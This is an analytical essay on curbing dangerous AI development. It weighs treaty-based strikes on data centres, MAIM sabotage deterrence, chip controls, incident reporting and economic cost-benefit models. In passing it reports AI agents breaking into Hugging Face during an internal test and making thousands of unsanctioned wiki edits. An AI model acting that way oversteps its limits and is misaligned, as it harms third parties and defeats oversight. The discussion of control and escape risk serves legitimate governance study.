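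### Pretext and escalation

A government might use a treaty like this as cover for a war it wanted anyway. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to take action in Cyprus with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and Turkish troops have stayed in the north ever since. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, which the 1960 treaty did not explicitly do. But Cyprus shows that limiting the aims of an intervention in a treaty can do little to restrain a state once its army has arrived.

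Green's work suggests a way to strengthen the draft. He argues that outsiders can't reliably discover a state's motives, and that the law should judge a defensive action by what the state did. Article XII includes some tests of this kind by requiring a state to name its targets and its conditions for stopping. A strike on a port or a presidential palace would be an obvious breach, whatever reasons the attacker gave.

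The requirement of proportionality limits the use of force less than it seems to. A 10% chance of human extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths, about ten times the toll of the Second World War, so nearly any strike looks proportionate. The useful limits are therefore the quality of the evidence and the chance that a strike would work. Success is doubtful if the project's staff and backup copies survive elsewhere.

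The danger of escalation depends largely on who owns the target. Members of the treaty promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action or treat it as a provocation. A nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and it might believe, perhaps correctly, that the attacker wanted to keep its own lead in AI.

### What the Gulf data-centre strikes did to civilians

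On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third, in Bahrain, possibly by hitting something nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.

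Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel when it struck the data centres, and it was not trying to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Its state television presented the strikes as a way to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy's military, though there is no public evidence that any military was using them. The strikes are still the best available evidence of how bombing a large data centre affects civilians.

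Fires and power cuts followed, and the water used by firefighters caused further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and 11 days later the centres were still not working normally. The known harm was small by the standards of war, but it could have been much worse, because hospitals, water supplies and transport increasingly depend on the same kind of computing. Moffet and Travers note that an accidental fire at one French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

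A centre used only to train new models would have fewer outside customers, so destroying one may do less harm than the Gulf strikes suggest. But the MIRI draft could increase the harm, because it would gather advanced chips into monitored facilities and let them keep running existing AI services. A government that secretly misused some of those chips would do so in buildings that many ordinary people relied on.

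A strike could satisfy every condition in Article XII and still be an unlawful attack on a civilian building under the law of war. Just Security explains that an attacker may target only objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the attacker must generally treat a building as civilian. A company training a dangerous model for commercial sale may contribute nothing to military action, even if the model could kill millions of people. A laboratory that supplies an army is more likely to qualify as a military target. Anthropic might have been in that position in early 2026, when the US military was still using its models.

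Scher and colleagues mention a much less violent possibility than bombing. The United States and China could agree to install switches in their large chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Each would have consented in advance. The switches would not affect a cluster that its owner had hidden, and each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an ordinary dispute.

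## Would threats work on developers who mean no harm?

Deterrence is attractive for a danger like AI because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. The law leaves little room for an actual strike, and a strike would hurt bystanders. But governments developed deterrence for opponents who knew they were opponents. An AI company that hopes to cure diseases and believes its next system is safe may not realise that it is doing what a government wants to deter.

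### What deterrence needs

Deterring someone means making them expect an action to do them more harm than good. In *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that presents only his own views, David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for this. The unwanted action must be impossible to take without crossing a line. The government making the threat must be able to detect a crossing and explain the line clearly. It must have the means to carry out its threat, and the target must believe that it would. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the target must respond to incentives.

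A speed camera meets these conditions fairly well. The speed limit is posted on a sign, the camera measures each car's speed, the fine arrives by post, and hardly any journey is worth losing a licence for.

Abecassis also distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces the target that the action will fail, as a bank vault does. Punishment convinces the target that it will regret the action even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided it is credible.

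### A target that thinks it is doing good

In some ways a well-meaning company is easy to threaten, because it has shareholders, bank accounts, a headquarters and staff who don't want to go to prison. A government has almost nothing to threaten a cult with if its members want to release a plague and expect to die in it.

Threats are harder to use against well-meaning developers because they may disagree with regulators about whether a new model is dangerous at all. A bomber, by contrast, agrees with the police about what a bomb does. A developer that trusts its own safety tests will assume that a law against reckless training is aimed at its competitors. Most drivers think they drive well, but they still brake for speed cameras, which measure speed and not judgement. A threat is therefore likely to work better if the developer can tell where the line is without first admitting that its work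 is dangerous. For example, the rule could depend on the size of a training run or whether the monitoring software is switched on.

Threats work worst on developers who haven't noticed a risk, because they don't weigh the penalty for taking it. The OpenAI staff who restarted testing in July 2026 apparently didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. A penalty can still make a company look harder for risks beforehand. If running hacking agents unmonitored had been an offence, somebody in the legal department would probably have asked whether the monitor was on.

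A developer that sincerely believes each month of delay in AI causes thousands of deaths may pay a fine and carry on. Denial, which means preventing the work, suits this case better than punishment because it doesn't depend on changing the developer's mind. A threat also works only if the developer can safely comply. "Stop or I'll shoot" is effective only if the person threatened expects not to be shot after stopping. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it as soon as it stops has no similar assurance that stopping is safe.

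### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known proposal for deterring AI projects, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They imagine a government watching a rival state race towards superintelligence. The watching state may not survive if the rival loses control of the system, or if the rival keeps control and could then design weapons that nobody else can match. They therefore expect the watching state to sabotage the project before it is finished.

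This argument doesn't depend on the rival's motives. A state laboratory that wants to end cancer poses the same two dangers as one that wants to rule the world, although the paper's phrase "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" suggests that motives matter.

The threatened responses escalate from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. Each state would make its steps known in advance so that a rival could recognise a warning and back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, which states would leave alone.

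They believe that this stand-off already exists to some degree, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They have little faith in a voluntary pause, since armies want the abilities that would trigger one. They also fear that leaders in a race would accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

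### Can anyone see the line?

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react. Developers also approach the line gradually, so there may never be a clear moment when a rival can say they have crossed it. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That isn't fully automated research, but it is much closer than a few years earlier. A government that attacked at 80% would be bombing or hacking programmers at work, but if it waited for 100%, it might be too late.

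Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Laws also depend on vague words such as "reasonable".

These examples show that vague threats can deter people who know they are doing something hostile, such as someone about to black out a city. But a company whose engineers think they are improving a coding assistant needs a definition of what the threat covers, because otherwise it won't connect the threat with its own work.

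Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had gone too far. They also argue that sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because large training runs often go wrong without sabotage. A developer might mistake untraceable sabotage for a software fault, fix it and carry on.

Threats are also weaker because dangerous AI development is hard to detect. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less hardware than they expected. A state could just as easily make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that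 it was racing to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a rival makes a real dash in one year out of twenty, and spies detect nine out of ten dashes but also wrongly report one in a tenth of the quiet years. Over twenty years, they would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. These rates are invented, but real dashes are presumably rare, and when an event is rare, even good spies can raise more false alarms than true ones.

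Arnold also worries that if progress were sudden, a government might have only days to decide, and each side might attack first because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that bad information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a doctrine of preparing for sabotage gives states more ways to act on a false alarm.

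### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state that sabotages a nuclear power has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States could threaten massive retaliation and conceal its progress instead of giving in. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends part of that policy, a public US commitment to responses such as sanctions if anyone steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Making that commitment more convincing would make China's threat of sabotage less credible.

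Physical attacks would be especially provocative because civilian data centres also do military work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon's cloud hosts Maven, an American military system. The owner of such a data centre might reasonably see a strike on it as the start of a war.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In that case, a threat of war would become believable when there was the least time to act on it.

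However, a state may be able to frighten a rival without being willing to start a war. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn both of them, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. The lower steps of the MAIM ladder could frighten a rival in the same way, but they could also lead to war.

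Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, argue that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked by sabotage. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 20. Giving up in advance yields nothing, so the attempt is worth making unless sabotage has more than an 80% chance of defeating it. Abecassis doubts that sabotage is nearly that reliable. In the war games he has seen, the two sides slowed each other's projects but never stopped them.

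Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on defences, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused inspections and fortified its laboratories, others would learn that it was belligerent. The first two effects seem real, but the third is doubtful for a government that thinks its project is safe, because it might fortify a laboratory only because somebody had just attacked it.

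The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the difference. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's ability to hit back, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the loss from striking itself. A first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, victory must be worth more than 9,100 when π is 10%, but only about 122 when π is 90%. Submarines and hidden missiles kept π low, so both sides could wait. In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people, the loser can't strike back. The winner dominates everyone if it controls the system, and ruins everyone, including itself, if it doesn't.

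MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliating afterwards, so Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this misses the point. But the need to act in advance also makes MAIM unstable. A nuclear power could wait to be sure that an attack was real, while a state practising MAIM must act before it is sure, on evidence that may well be wrong.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats China as the saboteur and estimates a roughly 70% chance that it would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he estimates a 60% chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of a delay of at least six months. These are one person's guesses, but 25% is too low for a dependable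 safety policy. Barnett and Scher (2025), who favour an international halt, rate a world of mutual sabotage threats in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as having a medium risk of losing control of AI and a high risk of war.

MAIM is probably most effective against a state that already half believes its project is dangerous. Such a state has its own reasons to stop, and the threat of sabotage adds to them. A state that is confident in its engineers will think its rivals are trying to deprive it of the project's benefits.

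### Keeping chips and models out of reach

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect terrorists or small pariah states to respond to threats. They also propose denying these "rogue actors" the means to build or use dangerous AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they belonged. The chips could also verify their own location and shut down if smuggled. Developers would guard their finished models against theft and screen out malicious users.

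The leading example of denial is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Denial has a clear advantage over threats when the target means well, because a laboratory without enough chips can't train a very large model, however good its intentions and however sure it is of its own safety.

Controls designed for rogue actors mostly screen buyers by identity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would pass easily, because they are the legitimate customers the licences are meant to serve. To restrain a careless developer, a government would have to limit how many chips anyone may gather in one place or what anyone may do with them. Abecassis favours limits of this sort because outsiders can monitor chip factories and large concentrations of computing long before a dangerous model exists. He accepts that setting limits so early would delay some of AI's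 benefits.

Chip controls also weaken as algorithms improve, as DeepSeek showed. A country subject to them can't easily tell whether they are meant to prevent a catastrophe or to keep it behind. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, terms on which nobody would sell enriched uranium to a feared rival.

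Denial and sabotage also conflict. Barnett and Scher explain that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and do damage. That may be possible, since governments have far better hackers than terrorists do, but the same weakness lets a rival copy the model. Hendrycks and colleagues count theft of a model as a form of sabotage. Theft may help against domination by narrowing the thief's disadvantage, but it makes loss of control more likely because two governments then have a system that might escape.

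### What fear does to reporting

Deterrence depends on detection, and harsh penalties could stop companies from disclosing their own incidents. Aviation has the longest experience with this problem.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Google kept quiet about its three intrusions in the summer of 2026, so other AI developers went without a warning, much as TWA had.

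The US aviation regulator responded with a reporting scheme. It handed the scheme to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to a regulator that could ground them. NASA removes the names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally imposes no fine or suspension. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports.

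In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for most incidents they reported, and kept their names confidential. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase doesn't show what immunity would have achieved alone. For AI, combining immunity with mandatory reporting may be a more useful model than immunity alone.

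The evidence from medicine is more mixed. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, published a comparison of eight hospital units. The highest rate of detected medication errors was about ten times the lowest, and rates tended to be higher where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes openly. She concluded that the open units were probably revealing more errors, not making more, though eight units is a small sample. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff failed to report 62% of all the events because they hadn't thought of them as something to report, a problem that immunity doesn't solve.

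AI companies have also kept quiet without any threat of prison, as OpenAI did about the German wiki. *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, puts the agents' edits there at more than 15,000. Embarrassment and commercial caution seem to be enough to keep companies quiet. A sensible law would therefore punish concealment heavily and protect people who report promptly, as the Danish law did. It could still punish a company for deliberately breaking a clear rule, since NASA's scheme doesn't excuse deliberate violations.

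A company can't earn immunity from Chinese or American sabotage by publishing its mistakes, and a saboteur might learn where to strike from a candid report. A threatened company would naturally publish less, fortify its buildings and ask the army for protection. Hendrycks and colleagues think that putting data centres deep underground would be ruinously expensive and would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Secrecy is much cheaper. But METR could hardly have spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data if a defence ministry had classified them, and the Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk shows that military secrecy can badly harm people who live nearby.

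### A limit that binds rivals too

All this assumes the developer wants to cross the line. Many developers say they would rather not, but can't risk stopping alone. If they mean it, they may welcome a penalty for racing, as long as their rivals face it too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A simpler version shows what a penalty does. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. Each developer that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each developer would lose 10 and neither would get the prize. In the table, A's expected result comes first in each pair.

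| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty:** A holds back | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **No penalty:** A races | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |
| **Penalty of 4 for racing:** A holds back | 5, 5 | −1, 4 |
| **Penalty of 4 for racing:** A races | 4, −1 | −2, −2 |

Without a penalty, A and B each gain 3 by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would get 5 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Any penalty above 3 for racing makes holding back the better choice for each, so both get 5 and neither is penalized.

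The penalty needed to deter developers from racing depends on what they believe. If *q* is the risk that each racer adds and *C* is the cost of a disaster, the expected penalty must exceed 5 − *q*(10 + *C*), which is 3 with the numbers in the table. A developer that thinks racing is perfectly safe sets *q* at zero, so deterring it takes an expected penalty above 5. A developer that means no harm is therefore harder to deter when it is confident in its own safety. If the authorities catch only one racer in four, the nominal penalty for the developers in the table must exceed 12, which is more than the prize.

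Some evidence suggests that developers see themselves in this position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the statement's claim that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which almost exactly describes the table. But the signatories did not ask for penalties, and signing a statement requires little of them.

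Amodei had gone further in June, proposing that the government be able to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and similar accusations followed the calls for a slowdown in September. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that companies that want to slow down can just do so. He thinks they ask for intervention to get the state to protect them from competition.

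Sacks is wrong about the incentives if the table is even roughly right, because a developer's payoff falls from 2 to −1 if it holds back alone. His suspicion may still be justified, since a freeze suits whoever is ahead. Roussel and colleagues find situations in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of catching up. Aiden Gomez, whose smaller company Cohere would be among the laggards, objects to a few dominant companies setting the rules for everyone. His objection would hold against a limit that merely made it harder to enter the market, but a limit on dangerous capabilities that applied equally to the leaders' next models would partly answer it.

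An American law could change the incentives for every developer in the United States at once, and courts could enforce it, but it would not affect developers in China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Each government has a reason to spare its own companies the penalty as long as it expects the other to race.

No court can fine a superpower, so the pressure on governments has to come from elsewhere. It could come from sabotage, with all the problems described above, or from the governments' own fear of disaster. With *q* at 10%, the necessary penalty falls to zero once *C* reaches 40, that is, once a disaster seems four times as bad as winning seems good. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in their fuller model, and think that governments and the public are coming to see the potential harm as greater. If two governments were both convinced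 of this, they would have little need to threaten each other, though each would still want inspectors to confirm that the other had stopped.

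## What would restricting AI development cost, and when is the cost proportionate?

A government that fears a disaster enough may stop racing voluntarily, but it will first want to know what it would give up. Courts in many countries require restrictions on liberty to be proportionate, which means that the measure can achieve its aim, no milder measure would be enough, and the harm it does doesn't outweigh the good. A ban on advanced AI could fail this test if the work moved abroad, if a lighter rule would have worked as well, or if the ban caused more deaths than it prevented.

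### Would a restriction reduce the danger?

A ban in one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would stop large training runs worldwide, estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected another developer to catch up, probably in a couple of years.

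ITIF, the technology think tank that opposes the Sanders-Casar bill, concludes that an American ban would be worse than useless because China would carry on and gain a decisive lead, while the underlying risks would remain. This is a little overstated, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so stopping American development would probably slow China's too. But a law that bound only American companies would clearly remove less of the danger than a treaty signed by China, and it would harm the United States more, since a rival would overtake it.

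Restrictions might also drive developers abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies account for 80% of the danger, and a ban ends all their work at home, but three-quarters of that work reappears in countries with looser rules. The ban would remove only 20% of the total danger, or less if the new host countries were more careless. Large data centres are hard to move, and the United States could block exports of its chips to the companies' new locations, but engineers, money and copies of models move easily.

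A worldwide halt only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to improve safety methods. If developers resumed after ten years with the same safety methods and much better chips, progress might be faster and more dangerous than if they had never stopped. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep their proposed halt in place until researchers had solved the main problems of making AI do what people intend, which they think could take decades. They also warn that the treaty may work less well the longer governments wait to sign it.

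### Would something milder do?

One milder option is to let developers build very capable systems but require a delay before release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to raise concern about AI risk, favours this under many of the assumptions he tests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Developers would move quickly to AI that matches human abilities in every area, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Safety researchers could use the pause to study the actual system, and patients would get any new medicines sooner than under a ban.

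A late pause protects the public only if the system stays contained. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, long before any customer could have used them for such an attack. A company with a finished and very valuable product would also have more reason to end the pause early than one that had never started training.

Anthropic has suggested a different power in a draft federal bill. The Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described this in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the statement and criticises it, mainly because the bill would override state laws without setting a strong enough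 national standard. The power itself is attractive because it would stop one dangerous model and leave the rest of the industry alone. But if the evaluator needs a finished model to assess, the court may act too late to prevent an escape during training.

A government can adopt a ban without first trying every milder measure, because one failure might be irreversible, but it has to explain why it expects those measures to fail.

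### What would people lose?

In ITIF's statement on the bill, ITIF president Daniel Castro lists faster medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower prices among the benefits of more capable AI. He calls AI's benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, but gives no figures.

Castro's comparison is somewhat unfair. The benefits of existing models are tangible, but a ban would mainly give up the benefits of future models, and those benefits are predictions, as the risks are. His point is stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill, which could take some leading models away from people who already use them, than against the draft treaty, which would let people keep them.

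The economic loss could still be large. If better AI would have added one percentage point a year to growth, a ten-year ban would leave the economy about 9% smaller than it would have been. The loss in medicine could matter more. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or roughly 62 million a year. Nobody knows how many of those deaths better AI would prevent, or how soon. AI might design a drug in a week, but doctors would still have to test it on patients, and factories would have to make it.

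Investors would lose money too. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Charlie Warzel's complaint that AI companies hold the public "hostage" by warning that a slowdown would bring down the American economy. The companies have an interest in saying so, but investors have staked so much on AI that a sudden ban could cause a crash. A share price mostly reflects the profits investors expect from future products, so counting the lost products and the fall in the share price as separate costs counts much of the same loss twice. A government could reduce the shock by announcing limits early and letting companies keep selling their existing models, so that they still earn something from the data centres they have paid for.

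Scher and colleagues concede most of these drawbacks. They say their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to foreign inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) presents the best-known economic model of this trade-off. Jones, a Stanford economist, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it.

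Whether the cost of restricting AI is proportionate depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption per person. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. If the yearly risk of death from AI is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the gain, so it is worth continuing. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should stop at once.

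As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to another 10% of consumption, so even at a 1% risk it is eventually best to stop the AI. When to stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are. In the model, the best choice is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare can't rise above a certain level however much people consume, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

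Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for each benefit.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or below unappealing, because they imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited wealth. With a γ of 2 or 3, money alone justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they can directly offset the chance of an early death. Castro's appeal to medicine is therefore a much stronger argument against a ban than his appeal to productivity and prices.

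Jones says the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up". Halving the death rate is also a bold assumption, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. More importantly for the dispute over restriction, the second model compares adopting AI with never having it, but a society that waits ten years and then adopts a safer version still gets most of the benefit.

Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if safety work can reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model to cover some of these possibilities. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that society should pause temporarily in some cases where the original results had not shown this.

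### Bostrom's case for hurrying

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die anyway without some enormous advance in medicine. His simplest calculation assumes people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is a little over 40.

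Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. The average lifespan from that gamble is high only because the few who survived would gain so much. Assuming a smaller medical advance gives a more believable threshold. If superintelligence added 20 years to a remaining 40, Bostrom's method would allow a risk of up to 33%. But the interests of older and younger people conflict. By the same method, someone aged 80 with nine years left should accept a risk of up to 69% to gain 20 more, while a child with 70 years left should accept only 22%.

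Bostrom uses more detailed models to work out when to launch AI. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety work makes slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly helps, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

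These results count against restriction less than the 97% figure suggests. A five-year ban can fit them well if the risk is substantial and researchers use the time, but a permanent ban fits only the most pessimistic assumptions. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The calculations in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People* cover only people who are already alive, as the subtitle indicates. When he introduced the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best date. One reader objected that people want more than long, healthy lives for themselves; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone replied that this was true, but that people also want happy lives for their parents, who can't wait as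 long.

The person deciding may also put his own interests ahead of humanity's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that a selfish decision-maker who valued his own survival should accept even more. An ageing executive who hopes AI will cure him is therefore a poor judge of how much risk everyone else should bear.

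### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows when a restriction would save more lives than it cost. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody restricts it, and *r* the share of that chance the restriction removes. Let *q* be the chance that enforcement itself causes an equally deadly disaster, for example by starting a world war, and *N* the number of people alive. The restriction comes out ahead if

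(*p* × *r* − *q*) × *N* > lives lost to delay.

Suppose *p*, the chance that AI development kills everyone, is 5%. Suppose also that a restriction halves this risk, but enforcing it adds 0.5 percentage points, for a net reduction of 2 points. With 8.2 billion people alive, the restriction saves 164 million lives on average. If it also delays better AI by ten years, and better AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year (about 8% of all deaths), the delay results in 50 million deaths.

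If *p* is only 1%, enforcement adds as much risk as the restriction removes, so no reduction in risk offsets the deaths of people waiting for better medicine. With the other figures unchanged, the restriction breaks even when *p* is about 2.2%. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is well below that, at 0.38%, and the specialists' estimate is just above it, at 3%.

The other figures in the sum matter as much as *p*. In the table, *p* is 5% unless the first column gives another figure.

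| Situation | *r* | *q* | Lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide restriction for ten years | 0.5 | 0.5% | 164 million | 50 million | +114 million |
| The same, but *p* is 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0 | 50 million | −50 million |
| One country acts alone | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0 | 50 million | −50 million |
| Enforcement is likelier to cause a war | 0.5 | 2% | 41 million | 50 million | −9 million |
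| AI would have prevented every death | 0.5 | 0.5% | 164 million | 620 million | −456 million |
| Milder rules with a one-year delay | 0.4 | 0.1% | 156 million | 5 million | +151 million |

The third and fourth rows support the familiar objections that a country acting alone may remove too little of the danger to justify the delay, and that a treaty that depends on threats of bombing may lose much of what it gains. The fifth row is close to Bostrom's view of the problem. Someone who thinks AI would soon end death has good reason to oppose a ten-year halt even at a 5% risk, and would support one only if *p* exceeded about 16%.

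The last row shows why a worldwide ban can save many lives and still be disproportionate. The milder rules leave more of the danger in place, but they do better overall because they cost much less. If they removed only a fifth of the danger, their balance would fall to about 69 million, and the ban would be better. A supporter of the ban therefore has to show both that the danger is large and that milder rules would leave much of it in place.

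### What the sum leaves out

The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would mostly make future people wait for better medicine, so anyone who gives future generations even modest weight will usually favour more caution than the calculation supports. Jones found an exception. If AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to about 90%, because so many future people would live longer. But that result again assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. If it can adopt a safer version later, nearly all those future people would still live longer.

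The sum also gives every death equal weight. Extinction would kill children as well as the old, while most people who died of disease during a delay would be old. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore makes restriction look better, if lifespans stay roughly as they are. If AI could make people live for 1,400 years, an old person who died during the delay would lose almost as many years as a child, and this advantage for restriction would largely disappear.

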